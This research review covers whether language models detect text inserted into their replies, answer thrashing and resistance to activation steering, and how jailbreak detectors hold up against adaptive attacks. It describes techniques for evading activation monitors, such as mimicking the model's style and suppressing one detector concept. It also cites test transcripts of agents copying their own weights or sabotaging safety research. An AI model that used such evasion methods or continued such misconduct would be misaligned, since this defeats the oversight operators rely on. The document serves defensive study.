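The way Opus returned to its own view would rarely alert a reader to tampering. Another Claude model classified 596 of these replies and could give each more than one label. About 63% changed direction with a phrase such as "actually" or "on reflection", and 40% gave the usual answer without acknowledging the inserted one. Only 27% explicitly corrected the earlier text, and even then Opus might accept that text as its own. For example, after an inserted answer favouring a manicured lawn, it chose a wildflower garden and explained that its first answer had leaned toward what people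 conventionally value.

Detection depended heavily on how the researchers asked. In a separate comparison on inserted reasoning, Opus had a balanced accuracy of 72% with the standard question. A version that explained how prefills work and what to look for raised this to 86%, and letting Opus reason before answering raised it to 96%. Under the strongest version, Opus detected 95% of the insertions. When the question asked only whether Opus had written every word, without mentioning an attack, accuracy fell in every condition.

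A warning in the system prompt also raised detection by 24 to 28 points and resistance by 17 to 45. But when nobody had tampered with Opus's earlier turn, the warning increased how often it abandoned that turn's position from 1% to 12% of cases.

### Style affects detection, and preference affects resistance

Wang and colleagues varied the style and the opinion of the inserted text separately to find out what drives each measure. They had other models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.2, rephrase each passage while keeping its arguments. They then estimated the effect of each change as an odds ratio, the factor by which it multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p). For example, an odds ratio of 4.73 would raise a detection rate of 20% to 54%.

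Foreign wording affected detection in Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 (ratio 5.73) and Haiku 4.5 (ratio 22.7), but not in Gemini 3 Flash. It made almost no difference to resistance once the researchers accounted for the opinion expressed.

The opinion, by contrast, affected resistance much more than detection. Inserting the option that Opus normally rejects multiplied the odds of resistance by 32.4, enough to raise a rate of 2% to about 40%, but multiplied the odds of detection by only 1.74. Part of the effect on resistance follows from the definition, because a model that sticks to its usual choice counts as resisting only when the inserted text opposes that choice. Better evidence comes from comparing questions by how consistently Opus had answered them across the seven rephrasings. Opus resisted more often when its preference was more stable, while detection stayed about the same.

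Neither measure therefore tracks coercion itself. Detection responds mainly to unfamiliar wording, so it would also flag inserted text that supports what the model was going to say anyway. Resistance is closer to the definition of coercion because it depends on the inserted text going against the model's own tendency. But it is zero by definition whenever the inserted view still stands at the end of the reply, and those are the most important outputs to detect.

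Someone who knows that a model detects insertions by their style can imitate the model's own style. When the inserted passages were modelled on five examples of the model's ordinary replies, detection in Opus fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to zero for openings and from 9% to zero for earlier turns. Sonnet 4.5's detection rate for inserted reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. Resistance also fell, but by less.

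At the other extreme, the researchers rewrote the passages in pirate dialect, in capitals with many exclamation marks, and in a cute internet style full of stuttering and misspellings. Opus detected 88% to 93% of these. Gemma 3 27B, which had almost never reported an insertion, detected 1% of the passages in capitals and 96% of those in the internet style, so a low score in the main test doesn't always mean that a model can't notice foreign text. But Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 missed more than 90% of the passages in even the most conspicuous style.

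Opus's explanations also point to surface cues. When reasoning was inserted, Opus cited an unusual structure in 97% of its explanations, typically the visible thinking tag, which it rarely writes when answering a casual question. When an opening was inserted, it cited a mismatch in voice in 77% of explanations and claims it would not make, such as having a taste for chewy sweets, in 57%. These explanations may not describe how Opus reached its verdict. In the study's printed examples, its untampered answers contain the same thinking tag, and it never disowned its own text, so the tag alone probably does not explain its accuracy.

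### Objecting to a view without calling it foreign

The researchers also ran a higher-stakes version with 331 questions about power-seeking, deception and everyday morality. Opus's resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, but its balanced accuracy fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to chance. When Opus resisted, it blamed a leading question or apologised for overthinking its answer, and almost never described the inserted text as someone else's.

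This agrees with what Nguyen and colleagues found in open models, which disowned harmful replies but denied that anyone had tampered with them. It would also be misleading to infer from good behaviour that a model had detected an insertion, since Opus rejected 87% of the objectionable positions even though its answers to the direct question were little better than guesses.

An operator could flag a reply if the model either disowned it or reversed its position. Based on the figures for trivial preferences, this would miss 40% of cases with inserted reasoning and 63% of cases with an inserted earlier turn. It would also produce false alarms, because models sometimes reverse their positions without outside influence.

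### Longer and more realistic transcripts

Safety evaluators usually insert whole transcripts of an agent at work instead of a single sentence. Wang and colleagues used 500 transcripts, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as copying its own weights to an outside server or sabotaging research. They cut each transcript shortly before another misaligned step, let the model being tested continue from there, and then asked it whether it had written the earlier messages.

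Claude Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the misconduct transcripts, far above its rate for trivial preferences. But the researchers had no transcripts of Opus's own misconduct to serve as a control, and a model that always answered "not me" would have scored 100%. The unfamiliar style could also have contributed, since another model had written every word.

Here too, models often changed course without comment. GPT-5.2 did not continue the misbehaviour in about 94% of cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not in about 92%. But most models acknowledged in fewer than 10% of cases that the earlier actions were wrong. Opus 4.5 did so most often, at 48%.

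For harmless work, the researchers could include proper controls. Six models produced transcripts of everyday chats, routine agent tasks and attempts to fix real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench. Each model then judged its own transcripts and those of others. When a Claude model was the judge, the researchers left out transcripts by other Claude models, which might be too similar to its own to tell apart. The table gives balanced accuracy for three wordings of the question.

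| Transcripts | Model | Standard question | No mention of insertion | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software bugs | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 53.7% | 76.7% |
| Software bugs | Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3% | 52.7% | 86.3% |
| Software bugs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.0% | 77.3% | 67.0% |
| Software bugs | GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 42.2% | 58.2% |
| Everyday chats | Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.3% | 55.2% | 52.3% |
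| Everyday chats | Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.8% | 49.3% | 58.7% |
| Everyday chats | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.8% | 49.7% | 54.5% |
| Everyday chats | GPT-5.2 | 74.0% | 53.5% | 72.9% |

Opus 4.5 did well on software bugs and was close to chance on chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the reverse. A general ability to recognise their own text should carry over between kinds of transcript. When the question did not mention insertion, nearly all models were close to chance, with Sonnet 4.5 on software bugs the clearest exception.

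Some of the models' apparent ability to recognize their own transcripts came from cues that have little to do with authorship. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the bug fix had worked. Gemini claimed a successful fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and wrote that it remembered "the whole thinking process". Claude Opus 4.6 had a different bias and denied writing almost every software transcript, including most of its own successful ones.

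The testing software supplied another cue. When Inspect, the institute's evaluation framework, reloaded saved conversations, it could attach a hidden tag containing a message identifier to GPT-5.2's replies. The tag did not appear in the researchers' transcript viewer, but the tested model received it as part of the text. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tag as evidence that it had not written the message. On chats, Opus disowned 34% of the messages with the tags in place and 10% after the researchers removed them. On software transcripts, the rate rose from 43% to 51% after the tags were removed, though there were only 47 of these transcripts.

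A further experiment gave 14 models the same 198 conversations, with one assistant turn either left alone or replaced by text from another source. Each model rated how likely it was that a particular turn came from a different source than the rest. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings had an AUROC of 0.80. GPT-4o and two smaller OpenAI models scored below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate genuine turns as more suspicious than replaced ones. The conversations came from public datasets, not from the tested models, so the experiment measures whether a model can spot a turn that doesn't match its surroundings. A separate classifier could also attempt this without access to the model.

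When the researchers only asked for the conversation to continue, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies. In one easy case, they had replaced a turn in a conversation about Holocaust denial with a passage about a programming tool. Claude Sonnet 4 ignored the passage and continued with the original subject, although when asked, it rated the same turn as certain to be foreign. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier forum post from the project by Africa, Souly and colleagues, described models' ability to notice tampering as inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous.

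All these tests are behavioural, so they can't show whether a model's uncertainty rose as it read the inserted words, even when the model answered "me". In Llama-3.1-70B, entropy does rise as the model reads inserted words.

### What later system cards measure

Wang and colleagues recommended in June 2026 that developers test new models for this ability before release and report detection and resistance separately. Anthropic's system cards from that summer include measures of resistance. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model was slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, scores "full-turn prefill susceptibility", meaning concerning behaviour after an automated investigator inserts harmful turns in the model's voice.

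The Opus 5 card also includes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which models received a transcript of an agent already undermining safety research. Opus 5 actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples (0.1%), compared with 13.6% for Claude Mythos 5. This could mean that Opus 5 objects more strongly to sabotage, or that it more often recognises that it did not write the transcript. Neither the susceptibility score nor the continuation rate can distinguish these explanations. The institute warns that good results may come from a model recognising the test. In a separate comparison of paired examples, Opus 5 distinguished real usage from the institute's imitations 95% of the time.

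Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section on self-recognition bias but none on whether the models notice inserted replies. Recent Claude models no longer accept partly written replies, so outside researchers can repeat only the part of the study that inserts complete earlier turns. Opus 4.5 noticed the fewest insertions in that condition.

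## Models that struggle against an output in mid-reply

The models that Wang and colleagues tested usually dropped an inserted view without comment. In two other settings, models have written objections to their own words in the middle of a reply. Anthropic recorded this during the training of Claude Opus 4.6, where a faulty reward had taught the model a wrong answer. Other researchers recorded it in Llama-3.3-70B while altering its activations. The subject matter was harmless in both cases, so harmful content can't explain the objections.

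### A wrong answer learned in training

Opus 4.6 kept computing 24 but writing 48 when solving a geometry problem for the area S of a triangle. It correctly reached −½S = −12, which gives S = 24. As it kept writing 48, it switched to capital letters, blamed a demon and tried to settle for 48 just to move on. Its final reply derives S = 24 in one sentence and states the area as 48 in the next.

Anthropic calls this behaviour answer thrashing and had also seen it in Opus 4.5. It often occurred on problems where the answer key used in training was wrong. An attribution graph traced the answer "48" to a "say 48" feature that was already active during the problem statement. Anthropic also applied an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words, to a token in the problem statement. The oracle described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. The model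 being studied had apparently memorised 48 together with the problem, and then worked out 24 separately.

Both sides of the conflict are easier to identify here than in a jailbreak, where a harm signal may not push the model towards a different reply. But the analysis covers only one transcript, and Anthropic doesn't report suppressing the "say 48" feature to see whether the model would then answer 24.

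### Features for panic, frustration and error

Anthropic found three relevant sparse autoencoder features. One, which it labelled as self-deprecating acknowledgement of errors (usually slips in speaking or typing), was active in many thrashing transcripts. A frustration feature was active in some of them, but also when the model was stuck without wavering between two answers. In one example, it was active when Opus 4.6 tried to evaluate an integral and its approach led back to I = I.

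The third feature, for panic and anxiety, was also active in much reasoning that expressed no distress. Anthropic estimates that the feature was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes, excluding activations it considered spurious. An automatic alarm could not exclude those activations, so it would probably go off more often.

Before release, Anthropic interviewed three instances of Opus 4.6 about the model's situation. One instance said it considered thrashing a candidate for bad experience because "the model's own computation is being overridden by something external to its reasoning". This is an argument about the structure of the situation, made in a separate conversation rather than during a thrashing episode, so it can't show what the model detected at the time. At least some of the instances had also read a draft of the system card.

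Anthropic calls such interviews an imperfect way to learn a model's perspective. In its later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it also declines to treat measurements of emotion-related activations as evidence for or against subjective experience.

### Thrashing in later Claude models

Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6. That implies a rate of about 0.03% for Opus 4.6, whose panic feature was active in 0.5% of episodes. In 100,000 episodes, the feature would be active in about 500, and about 33 would contain thrashing. Even if the feature were active in all 33, at most about one in 15 of the episodes where it was active would contain thrashing. This calculation is rough because the two rates come from different estimates.

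The newer model, Mythos Preview, also thrashed over things such as variable names in code, where no wrong answer key was involved, which weakens the original explanation. Anthropic now suggests that memorised sequences in general can cause the behaviour. The model usually recovered and completed the task, but occasionally it gave up and returned something like an empty list.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used probes for emotion concepts, fitted to activations on synthetic stories about characters who feel a particular emotion, and averaged their readings over 40 examples of thrashing. Readings for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it struggled, and fell when it recovered. Readings for "safe", "content" and "calm" did the opposite. Because the rise coincides with the first error, the probes are probably not responding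 only to the later complaints.

However, negative emotion readings also rose when Mythos Preview repeatedly failed at a task. When it was asked to prove an inequality that could not be proved, the "desperate" reading rose until the model settled for a trivial special case. In another task, a faulty tool returned no output over 847 attempts. The "frustrated" reading peaked early, while "desperate" built up gradually. Nothing was forcing a particular word on the model in either case. The leading emotions and their timing differ somewhat from those in thrashing. A detector might be able to use these differences to tell repeated failure from thrashing, but Anthropic reports no test of this.

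Another limitation is that the probes respond to emotion in any character in the conversation, including the user, and they gave strong negative readings when users were distressed. A monitor would need to distinguish a model struggling with its own words from a model comforting someone.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported broader measures for Claude Opus 5, based on judgements of training transcripts. It counted a transcript as showing sustained uncertainty if the model committed to an answer and then changed its mind at least ten times. The share of such transcripts never exceeded 4% during Opus 5's post-training, but had exceeded 10% early in Opus 4.8's. Frustrated outbursts with swearing were more common than in Opus 4.8, but peaked at 0.2%, compared with 0.4% for Claude Mythos 5.

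These measures capture struggles with different causes. In one transcript, Opus 5 switched its answer to a probability problem 30 times, mostly between 1/3 and 2/5, with much the same shouting as Opus 4.6 when it wavered between 24 and 48. But the question was ambiguous, and Opus 5 had found two defensible answers. The reversals and apparent distress don't show that something had pushed the model towards one of them.

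### Restarts under activation steering

In the second setting, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) controlled the push directly. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, they gave five open models 38 requests for explanations, on topics from mathematics to housekeeping. For each reply, they chose a sparse autoencoder feature unrelated to the request and added its direction to the residual stream at every token. They set the strength so that a model's first attempts averaged 30 out of 100 for relevance. A judge model split each reply into attempts wherever the model explicitly started again, for example with "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt.

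In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards a feature for body positions. The model began to discuss standing, sitting and lying, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then explained probability. Its score rose from 0 to 75. The steering was still active during the second attempt, which contained a stray reference to a law of optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies. About half of these restarts improved on the first attempt, so the model visibly recovered in 3.8% of all steered replies. The rate was below 1% in the four smaller models, which came from the Llama and Gemma families. None of the 7,892 replies without steering contained a restart. Steering Llama-3.3-70B with directions computed from Wikipedia text instead of features gave a similar recovery rate of 3.6%.

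The model recovered most often when the steering was slightly weaker than the standard setting. Stronger steering made the text repetitive and incoherent, and the model recovered less often. Telling the model to stop and return to the subject if it went off-topic raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%, but the share of restarts that succeeded stayed about the same. Further training on examples of self-correction had a similar effect on Llama-3.1-8B, which restarted more often but no more successfully.

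To find features involved in restarting, McKenzie and colleagues compared the model's ordinary replies with the same replies shuffled among the wrong requests. They found 26 features whose activity differed between the two. Ablating all 26 during steering lowered the restart rate by about a quarter, from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating random features with similar activity did not lower the recovery rate. On 20 new requests, ablating the 26 features reduced recovery by 30% to 45%.

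These features therefore pass the causal test, at least in part, but most restarts remained after the ablation. Only about half of the features were more active on mismatched replies, and the rest were more active on matched ones. The researchers did not go as far as calling them a monitoring circuit.

### Noticing the text and resisting the push

A steered model might restart because it detects the change in its activations, or because it recognizes that the text it has written is irrelevant. To separate these possibilities, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered replies and used them as prefills for the same model without steering, so that the text was the only thing disturbing its activations.

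The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. It succeeded in about 95% of its restarts, compared with about 50% under steering. Irrelevant text can therefore trigger a restart without steering, and steering seems to make the problem harder to detect and correct. The steered model might still use some information from its altered activations, but these results can be explained without it.

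This explains the restart better than what follows. After a restart, the steering continues to push the model off-topic at every token, yet the second attempt is often relevant. Perhaps the model stays on topic simply because its latest sentences are on topic, in the same way that a prefilled answer encourages more of the same. The researchers tested this with 447 episodes of recovery, using a separate relevance score:

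- **No on-topic text.** The model wrote under steering from the start. The average score was 8.7.
- **Ordinary on-topic text.** The model continued, under steering, from relevant text that it had written without steering. This text was as long as the passage that had followed the restart in the original reply. The average score was 30.4.
- **The original recovery.** The researchers scored what the steered model had actually written after its restart. The average score was 54.5.

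Relevant text raised the score by about 22 points, while the original recovery was about 46 points above the starting level, so recent on-topic text can account for roughly half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues offer several explanations for the rest. The wording of a correction may guide the model more strongly than ordinary relevant text, the act of correcting may activate other mechanisms, or the model may use the disturbance to identify what to suppress.

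Selection may also explain some of the remaining difference. A recovery, as defined in the paper, is a restart that improved the answer. If the 447 episodes were selected this way, the original recoveries had already turned out well, while the continuations in the other two conditions were new attempts that could turn out well or badly. A fairer comparison would have the steered model generate new continuations from just after its restart phrase.

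### Training models to report steering

Since models seldom object to steering by themselves, a developer might train them to report it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, did this with seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They added a vector v for a concept, at strength α, to the activation h at the last token of the prompt:

h′ = h + αv.

The models learned to say whether someone had injected a concept and to name it. In half of the detection examples, the model had to identify an injected concept. In a quarter, the researchers injected one concept while the prompt suggested a different one. The rest contained random vectors or untouched activations, so that the models would not learn to always answer yes.

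The researchers expected this to be learnable because a vector shifts the activation away from its usual range. In their simplified statistical model, how easily a detector can notice the shift depends on

α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v),

where Σ describes how activations ordinarily vary. As an invented example, suppose v has length 3 and activations along it ordinarily vary with a standard deviation of 2, independently of other directions. At α = 0.5, the result is 0.75, and at α = 2 it is 3. With a threshold that allows 5% false alarms, the best detector would catch about 19% of the weaker injections and 91% of the stronger ones. Gemma 2 9B showed a similarly steep rise after training. It detected none of the injections at a strength of 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

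On 121 concepts absent from training, Qwen 2.5 32B detected 95.5% of injections and correctly named the concept in 71.2% of cases. Before training, it had detected 7.9%. None of the seven models gave a false alarm on trials without an injection in the main test, but Gemma's false positive rate was 4% to 6% when the researchers varied the token position of the injection.

The trained models had learned to recognise a certain family of directions. Gemma detected at least 89% of injections when the vectors were computed differently but pointed in nearly the same direction as the training vectors, and 9% or less when their cosine similarity to the training vectors was below 0.3. Someone could therefore evade the detector with a sufficiently different vector, as long as it still changed the model's behaviour as intended.

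Detecting an injection did not help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of the models towards a plausible wrong answer on each of 150 factual questions. The table shows how often the models gave that answer, averaged over six steering strengths.

| Model | Concept injections detected after training | Steered to the wrong answer, before training | Steered to the wrong answer, after training |
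|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

Every model became easier to steer after training, partly because strong steering had often made the original models too incoherent to give the intended wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's replies were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer more often. Models that detected injections better did not consistently become more susceptible to steering. Qwen 2.5 7B detected most injections but had the smallest increase in susceptibility.

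The training also made Qwen 2.5 32B less safe. When the researchers steered it towards complying with harmful requests, the trained version complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original at every steering strength. The trained version already complied with 23% of the requests without steering, compared with 1% for the original, so much of the difference came from damage done by the training itself. Training also lowered Gemma's score on a mathematics test from 82.8% to 13.0%. Reducing the changes to its weights by a tenth preserved detection but raised the score only to 33.2%.

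An analysis of Gemma suggests why a model can report an injected vector without resisting it. As the vector passes through the later layers, its effect gradually turns towards a shared direction that leads the model to report an injection. Adding the predicted final effect directly at the last layer made the model as likely to report an injection as ordinary steering did. This process need not cancel the vector's influence on the rest of the reply. In a similar result with prefills, Nguyen and colleagues found that training models to disown forced replies made most of the models easier to attack.

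### Whether these signals could serve as alarms

Checking for a restart phrase is the simplest way to detect steering, and it needs no access to activations. In the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, it would have flagged 7.4% of the steered replies and none of the unsteered ones. But the test for false positives covered only 38 straightforward requests to models that don't normally correct themselves in mid-reply. Reasoning models often correct themselves without any interference, so the same check would often flag their unsteered replies.

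The 26 features might catch some steered replies in which the model doesn't restart. Across 146 episodes of self-correction, they were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic passage as in replies without self-correction. But McKenzie and colleagues chose these features by comparing relevant and irrelevant replies that nobody had steered, so an alarm based on them would probably respond to irrelevance from any cause. It could also miss the attacks that matter most, because when someone steers a model into answering a harmful request, the reply fits the request. The researchers have not tested steering towards harmful content.

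The emotion-related features have a similar weakness, since they are also active when a model is stuck on a hard problem. Anthropic studied them mainly in transcripts where the struggle was already visible. A model that wrote 48 without visible struggle would be a greater concern, because a reader would have no warning. There is no evidence yet that the panic or frustration features would be active then. The "say 48" feature might be, but it is specific to one answer, which the developer would have to know to look for.

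Trained detection has much lower error rates, but only for the kinds of vector used in training, and the training degrades the model considerably. It also offers little protection against an outsider who can alter activations, because that person could usually run the original model instead. It is more relevant to safety tests in which the developer steers a model and assumes the model cannot detect the steering.

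The most practical use so far is in training, where Anthropic sometimes used signs of negative affect to find and fix poorly framed tasks. Developers can tolerate many false alarms in this setting because each one takes only the time needed to check a problem. They also don't need to distinguish coercion from confusion, since a wrong answer key and an ambiguous question both need correcting.

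## Jailbreak detectors tested by attackers who know them

A detector that guards a deployed model has opponents who can study it, unlike developers' use of signs of distress to find faulty training problems. Many tests use attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the detector and designs the attack to evade it. In the strictest tests, the attacker knows the model's weights, the directions the detector reads and the detector's thresholds. Few outsiders would know this much about a closed model, but the assumption is realistic for an open-weight model guarded by a published detector.

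### An alarm that needs two signals

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a literal conflict detector. It flags a prompt only if it activates both a "toxic concept" and a "jailbreak concept". The first should mean that the model represents the request as harmful, and the second that something in the prompt is pushing the model to comply anyway.

Both concepts are directions in activation space, read at the last token of the prompt. For the toxic concept, the researchers paired harmful prompts with harmless ones at random, subtracted one activation from the other in each pair, and took the single direction that best accounts for these differences. For the jailbreak concept, they did the same with jailbreak prompts and plain harmful ones. A new prompt with activation h then gets two scores:

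s_toxic = cos(h − average for harmless prompts, v_toxic)

s_jailbreak = cos(h − average for harmful prompts, v_jailbreak)

Each score uses the layer where the two groups of prompts differ most, and each has its own threshold. Setting up the detector for one type of attack takes about 30 prompts from each group.

A plain harmful request should activate only the toxic concept, so JBShield lets it through and relies on the model to refuse it. This is an advantage over harm probes such as Kwon's, which respond equally to disguised and undisguised requests. But JBShield still detects a jailbreak only when the request is harmful, so it would fail the harmless-coercion test.

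The directions do not fully match the concepts they are named after. When Zhang, Zhai and colleagues looked for the words that best matched each direction in Mistral-7B, the toxic direction from plain harmful prompts gave words such as "caution" and "warning", and several jailbreak directions gave words of agreement. Other jailbreak directions gave words for how the request was disguised, such as "translate" for requests in Zulu, "decode" for encoded text and "persona" for role-play. A direction computed from the difference between jailbreak prompts and plain ones will pick up their format, whether or not that format makes the model comply.

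In tests with nine attacks on five open models, JBShield had an average accuracy of 0.95. When the researchers used the two directions to strengthen the toxic concept and weaken the jailbreak concept in the model, the average attack success rate fell from 61% to 2%. This is good evidence on the causal test, because it shows that the directions influence what the model writes.

### Similarity to a list of refusal words

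*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measures only one side of the conflict. The detector is for models that accept images as well as text. It uses a list of 20 tokens (words and word fragments) that tend to appear when such a model objects to a request, including "sorry", "unfortunately" and "illegal". The refusal vector built from these tokens has a 1 for each token on the list and a 0 for every other token in the model's vocabulary.

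The detector converts each layer's activation at the last token of the prompt into scores for the whole vocabulary, then computes the cosine similarity between those scores and the refusal vector. It combines these similarities over a range of layers, which the researchers chose using six safe and six unsafe example prompts, and flags the prompt if the total is high. The average AUROC on four collections of prompts was between 0.83 and 0.92, depending on the model.

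The researchers found that jailbreak prompts produced a weaker refusal signal than direct harmful requests, and that the signal peaked in later layers. Attacks succeeded more often when the peak came later. This is a weakness in the design, because the detector depends on a signal that an effective jailbreak reduces, even if the attacker doesn't know the detector exists.

### A profile of 15 numbers

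In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) propose a detector called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), which looks for unusual combinations of refusal readings. For Llama-3-8B, RTV computes the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32 for each of the last five tokens of the prompt, giving a profile f of 15 numbers.

The detector compares the profile with those of known prompts by the Mahalanobis distance,

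d = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)],

where μ is the average profile of a group and Σ describes how much the 15 numbers vary and how they vary together. The same difference counts for more if the number is normally stable, or if it breaks a pattern that the numbers normally follow.

Suppose the profile had only two numbers. For harmless prompts, each averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and they tend to rise and fall together (correlation 0.8). One new prompt gives (0.3, 0.3) and another gives (0.3, 0.1), so all four readings are exactly one standard deviation from the average. For the first prompt, d² = (1 − 1.6 + 1)/0.36 = 1.11, so d is about 1.05. For the second, d² = (1 + 1.6 + 1)/0.36 = 10, so d is about 3.16. The second prompt is three times as far from normal because one reading is above average and the other below.

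RTV computes the distance from a prompt to a group of 100 harmless prompts and to a group of 100 plain harmful ones, and keeps the smaller distance. It flags the prompt if this distance is larger than for 95% of the known prompts. Like JBShield, it lets undisguised harmful requests through, but it doesn't need the examples of jailbreaks that JBShield needs, because it flags any unusual prompt.

### Two detectors that failed their retests

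JBShield's developers reported a 0% attack success rate in their own adaptive test on Llama-3-8B. Derya and Sunar found neither a detailed description of that test nor its code, so they designed a new attack on the same model. They counted an attempt as successful only if the model gave an unsafe answer and the detector raised no alarm. The attack's success rate averaged 46.2% across five settings and reached 53.4% in the most successful one. An attack that overcame the model's refusals but ignored JBShield succeeded at most 6.1% of the time, so testing with that attack alone would have made the detector look strong.

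The percentages leave out prompts for which the attack produced no candidate. In the best setting, it produced 88 candidates for 100 requests, so its 53.4% success rate represents 47 successes. Recalibrating JBShield with more or fewer examples did not fix the problem, and one calibration raised the success rate to 64.1%. When the researchers also switched on the part of JBShield that alters activations, the attack still succeeded in up to 38.0% of cases.

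The detector raises an alarm only when both the jailbreak concept and the toxic concept are active, so an attacker can evade it by suppressing either one. In the attack's best setting, the jailbreak concept was active in every attack prompt and the toxic concept in none. A rule that flagged a prompt when either concept was active would be harder to evade this way, but it would also flag plain harmful requests and might flag harmless ones in an unusual format.

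The attack left some internal traces of harm. At layer 18, the refusal readings for these prompts lay between those for harmless and harmful prompts. By layer 32, they had moved towards the harmful group, but the toxic concept remained below its threshold at the one layer where JBShield monitors it. This inconsistency between layers gave Derya and Sunar the idea for RTV.

HiddenDetect did worse. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested it on two text-only models. Against an ordinary version of the attack, it had an AUROC of 0.79 on Llama-2-7B and 0.95 on Vicuna-7B. Against a version that took the detector into account, it caught 4% of attack prompts on Llama-2 and none on Vicuna. That version still got past the models' own refusals in 81% of cases on Llama-2 and 90% on Vicuna. Jiang and colleagues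 built HiddenDetect for image-and-text models, but they had said that the method also works on text-only jailbreaks.

Studies have shown that attackers can evade monitors that read a model's activations. Researchers still disagree about how much harder a better design can make evasion.

### Suppressing refusal while looking normal

RTV caught all 164 prompts designed to beat JBShield. At a stricter threshold that flagged only 1% of legitimate prompts, it caught 81%. Those prompts targeted a different detector, so Derya and Sunar also attacked RTV with full knowledge of its profile, calibration data and threshold. The strongest attack succeeded on 7% of requests and needed an average of 515 search steps per request, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield.

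Derya and Sunar's explanation for this is that the attacker's two aims conflict. The attacker must suppress the model's refusal to get an answer, which pushes the readings along the refusal direction away from their usual values. But the attacker must also keep all 15 readings close to those of a legitimate prompt to escape detection. They call this conflict fundamental and say that most prompts cannot do both.

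The two aims are compatible in principle, since the model doesn't refuse an ordinary harmless request and the request's profile is normal. The difficulty is giving a harmful request the same profile while keeping enough of its meaning for the model to answer it. The geometry doesn't rule this out, and the attack succeeded for 7% of requests. Derya and Sunar suggest that these requests had activations naturally closer to those of harmless prompts.

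Some ordinary jailbreaks come close to doing this without any knowledge of RTV. The researchers tested both detectors on existing attacks, with 50 prompts of each kind. These are some of the results:

| Type of attack | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 77% | 58% |
| Automatically evolved role-play (AutoDAN) | 97% | 72% |
| Appended strings of odd text (GCG) | 98% | 88% |
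| Prompts collected from real users | 91% | 96% |
| Translation into Zulu | 99% | 100% |
| Encoded text (Base64) | 97% | 100% |
| Informed attack on JBShield (164 prompts) | about 0% | 100% |

RTV missed 42% of the fluent prompts. The table omits how many of them would have produced a harmful answer, so this is not an attack success rate. It does show that harmful requests in a fluent disguise have a normal profile fairly often. JBShield's higher scores also depend on having a separate jailbreak direction for each type of attack, an advantage that a real operator might not have.

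The perfect scores for Zulu and Base64 need a control that uses harmless prompts in Zulu and Base64. The harmless prompts in the test were ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public collection. RTV might flag a harmless question in Zulu just as often as a harmful one. If so, the detector would be measuring how far a prompt is from the calibration examples, and people who write in less common languages would trigger most of the false alarms.

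The 7% figure is also uncertain. With 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 14%. The search stopped after 600 steps, and most requests used nearly all of them, so a longer search might raise the figure. The paper's printed formula for the informed attack also conflicts with its description. According to the text, one part of the formula draws the profile towards that of harmless prompts, but as printed it would reward the opposite. This may be only a misprint, but if the experiment used the printed version, that part of the formula was hindering the attack, and 7% would underestimate what a competent attacker could do.

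Even if the 7% success rate is accurate, the defense makes attacks harder without ruling them out. Someone who needs one harmful answer and has ten different requests to try would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%, if the attempts were independent. The protection may be much better against an attacker set on one particular request, since success seems to depend on the request. The 13-fold increase in effort also offers limited protection, since it would deter a casual attacker more than one with plenty of computing power.

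### Ranking a prompt's neighbours at every layer

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested HiddenDetect and three other detectors to motivate their own, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK). MTK also follows a prompt through the layers, but uses no refusal direction. It stores activations for 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At each layer, it sorts them by distance from the new prompt and records how far down the list the nearest harmless ones appear.

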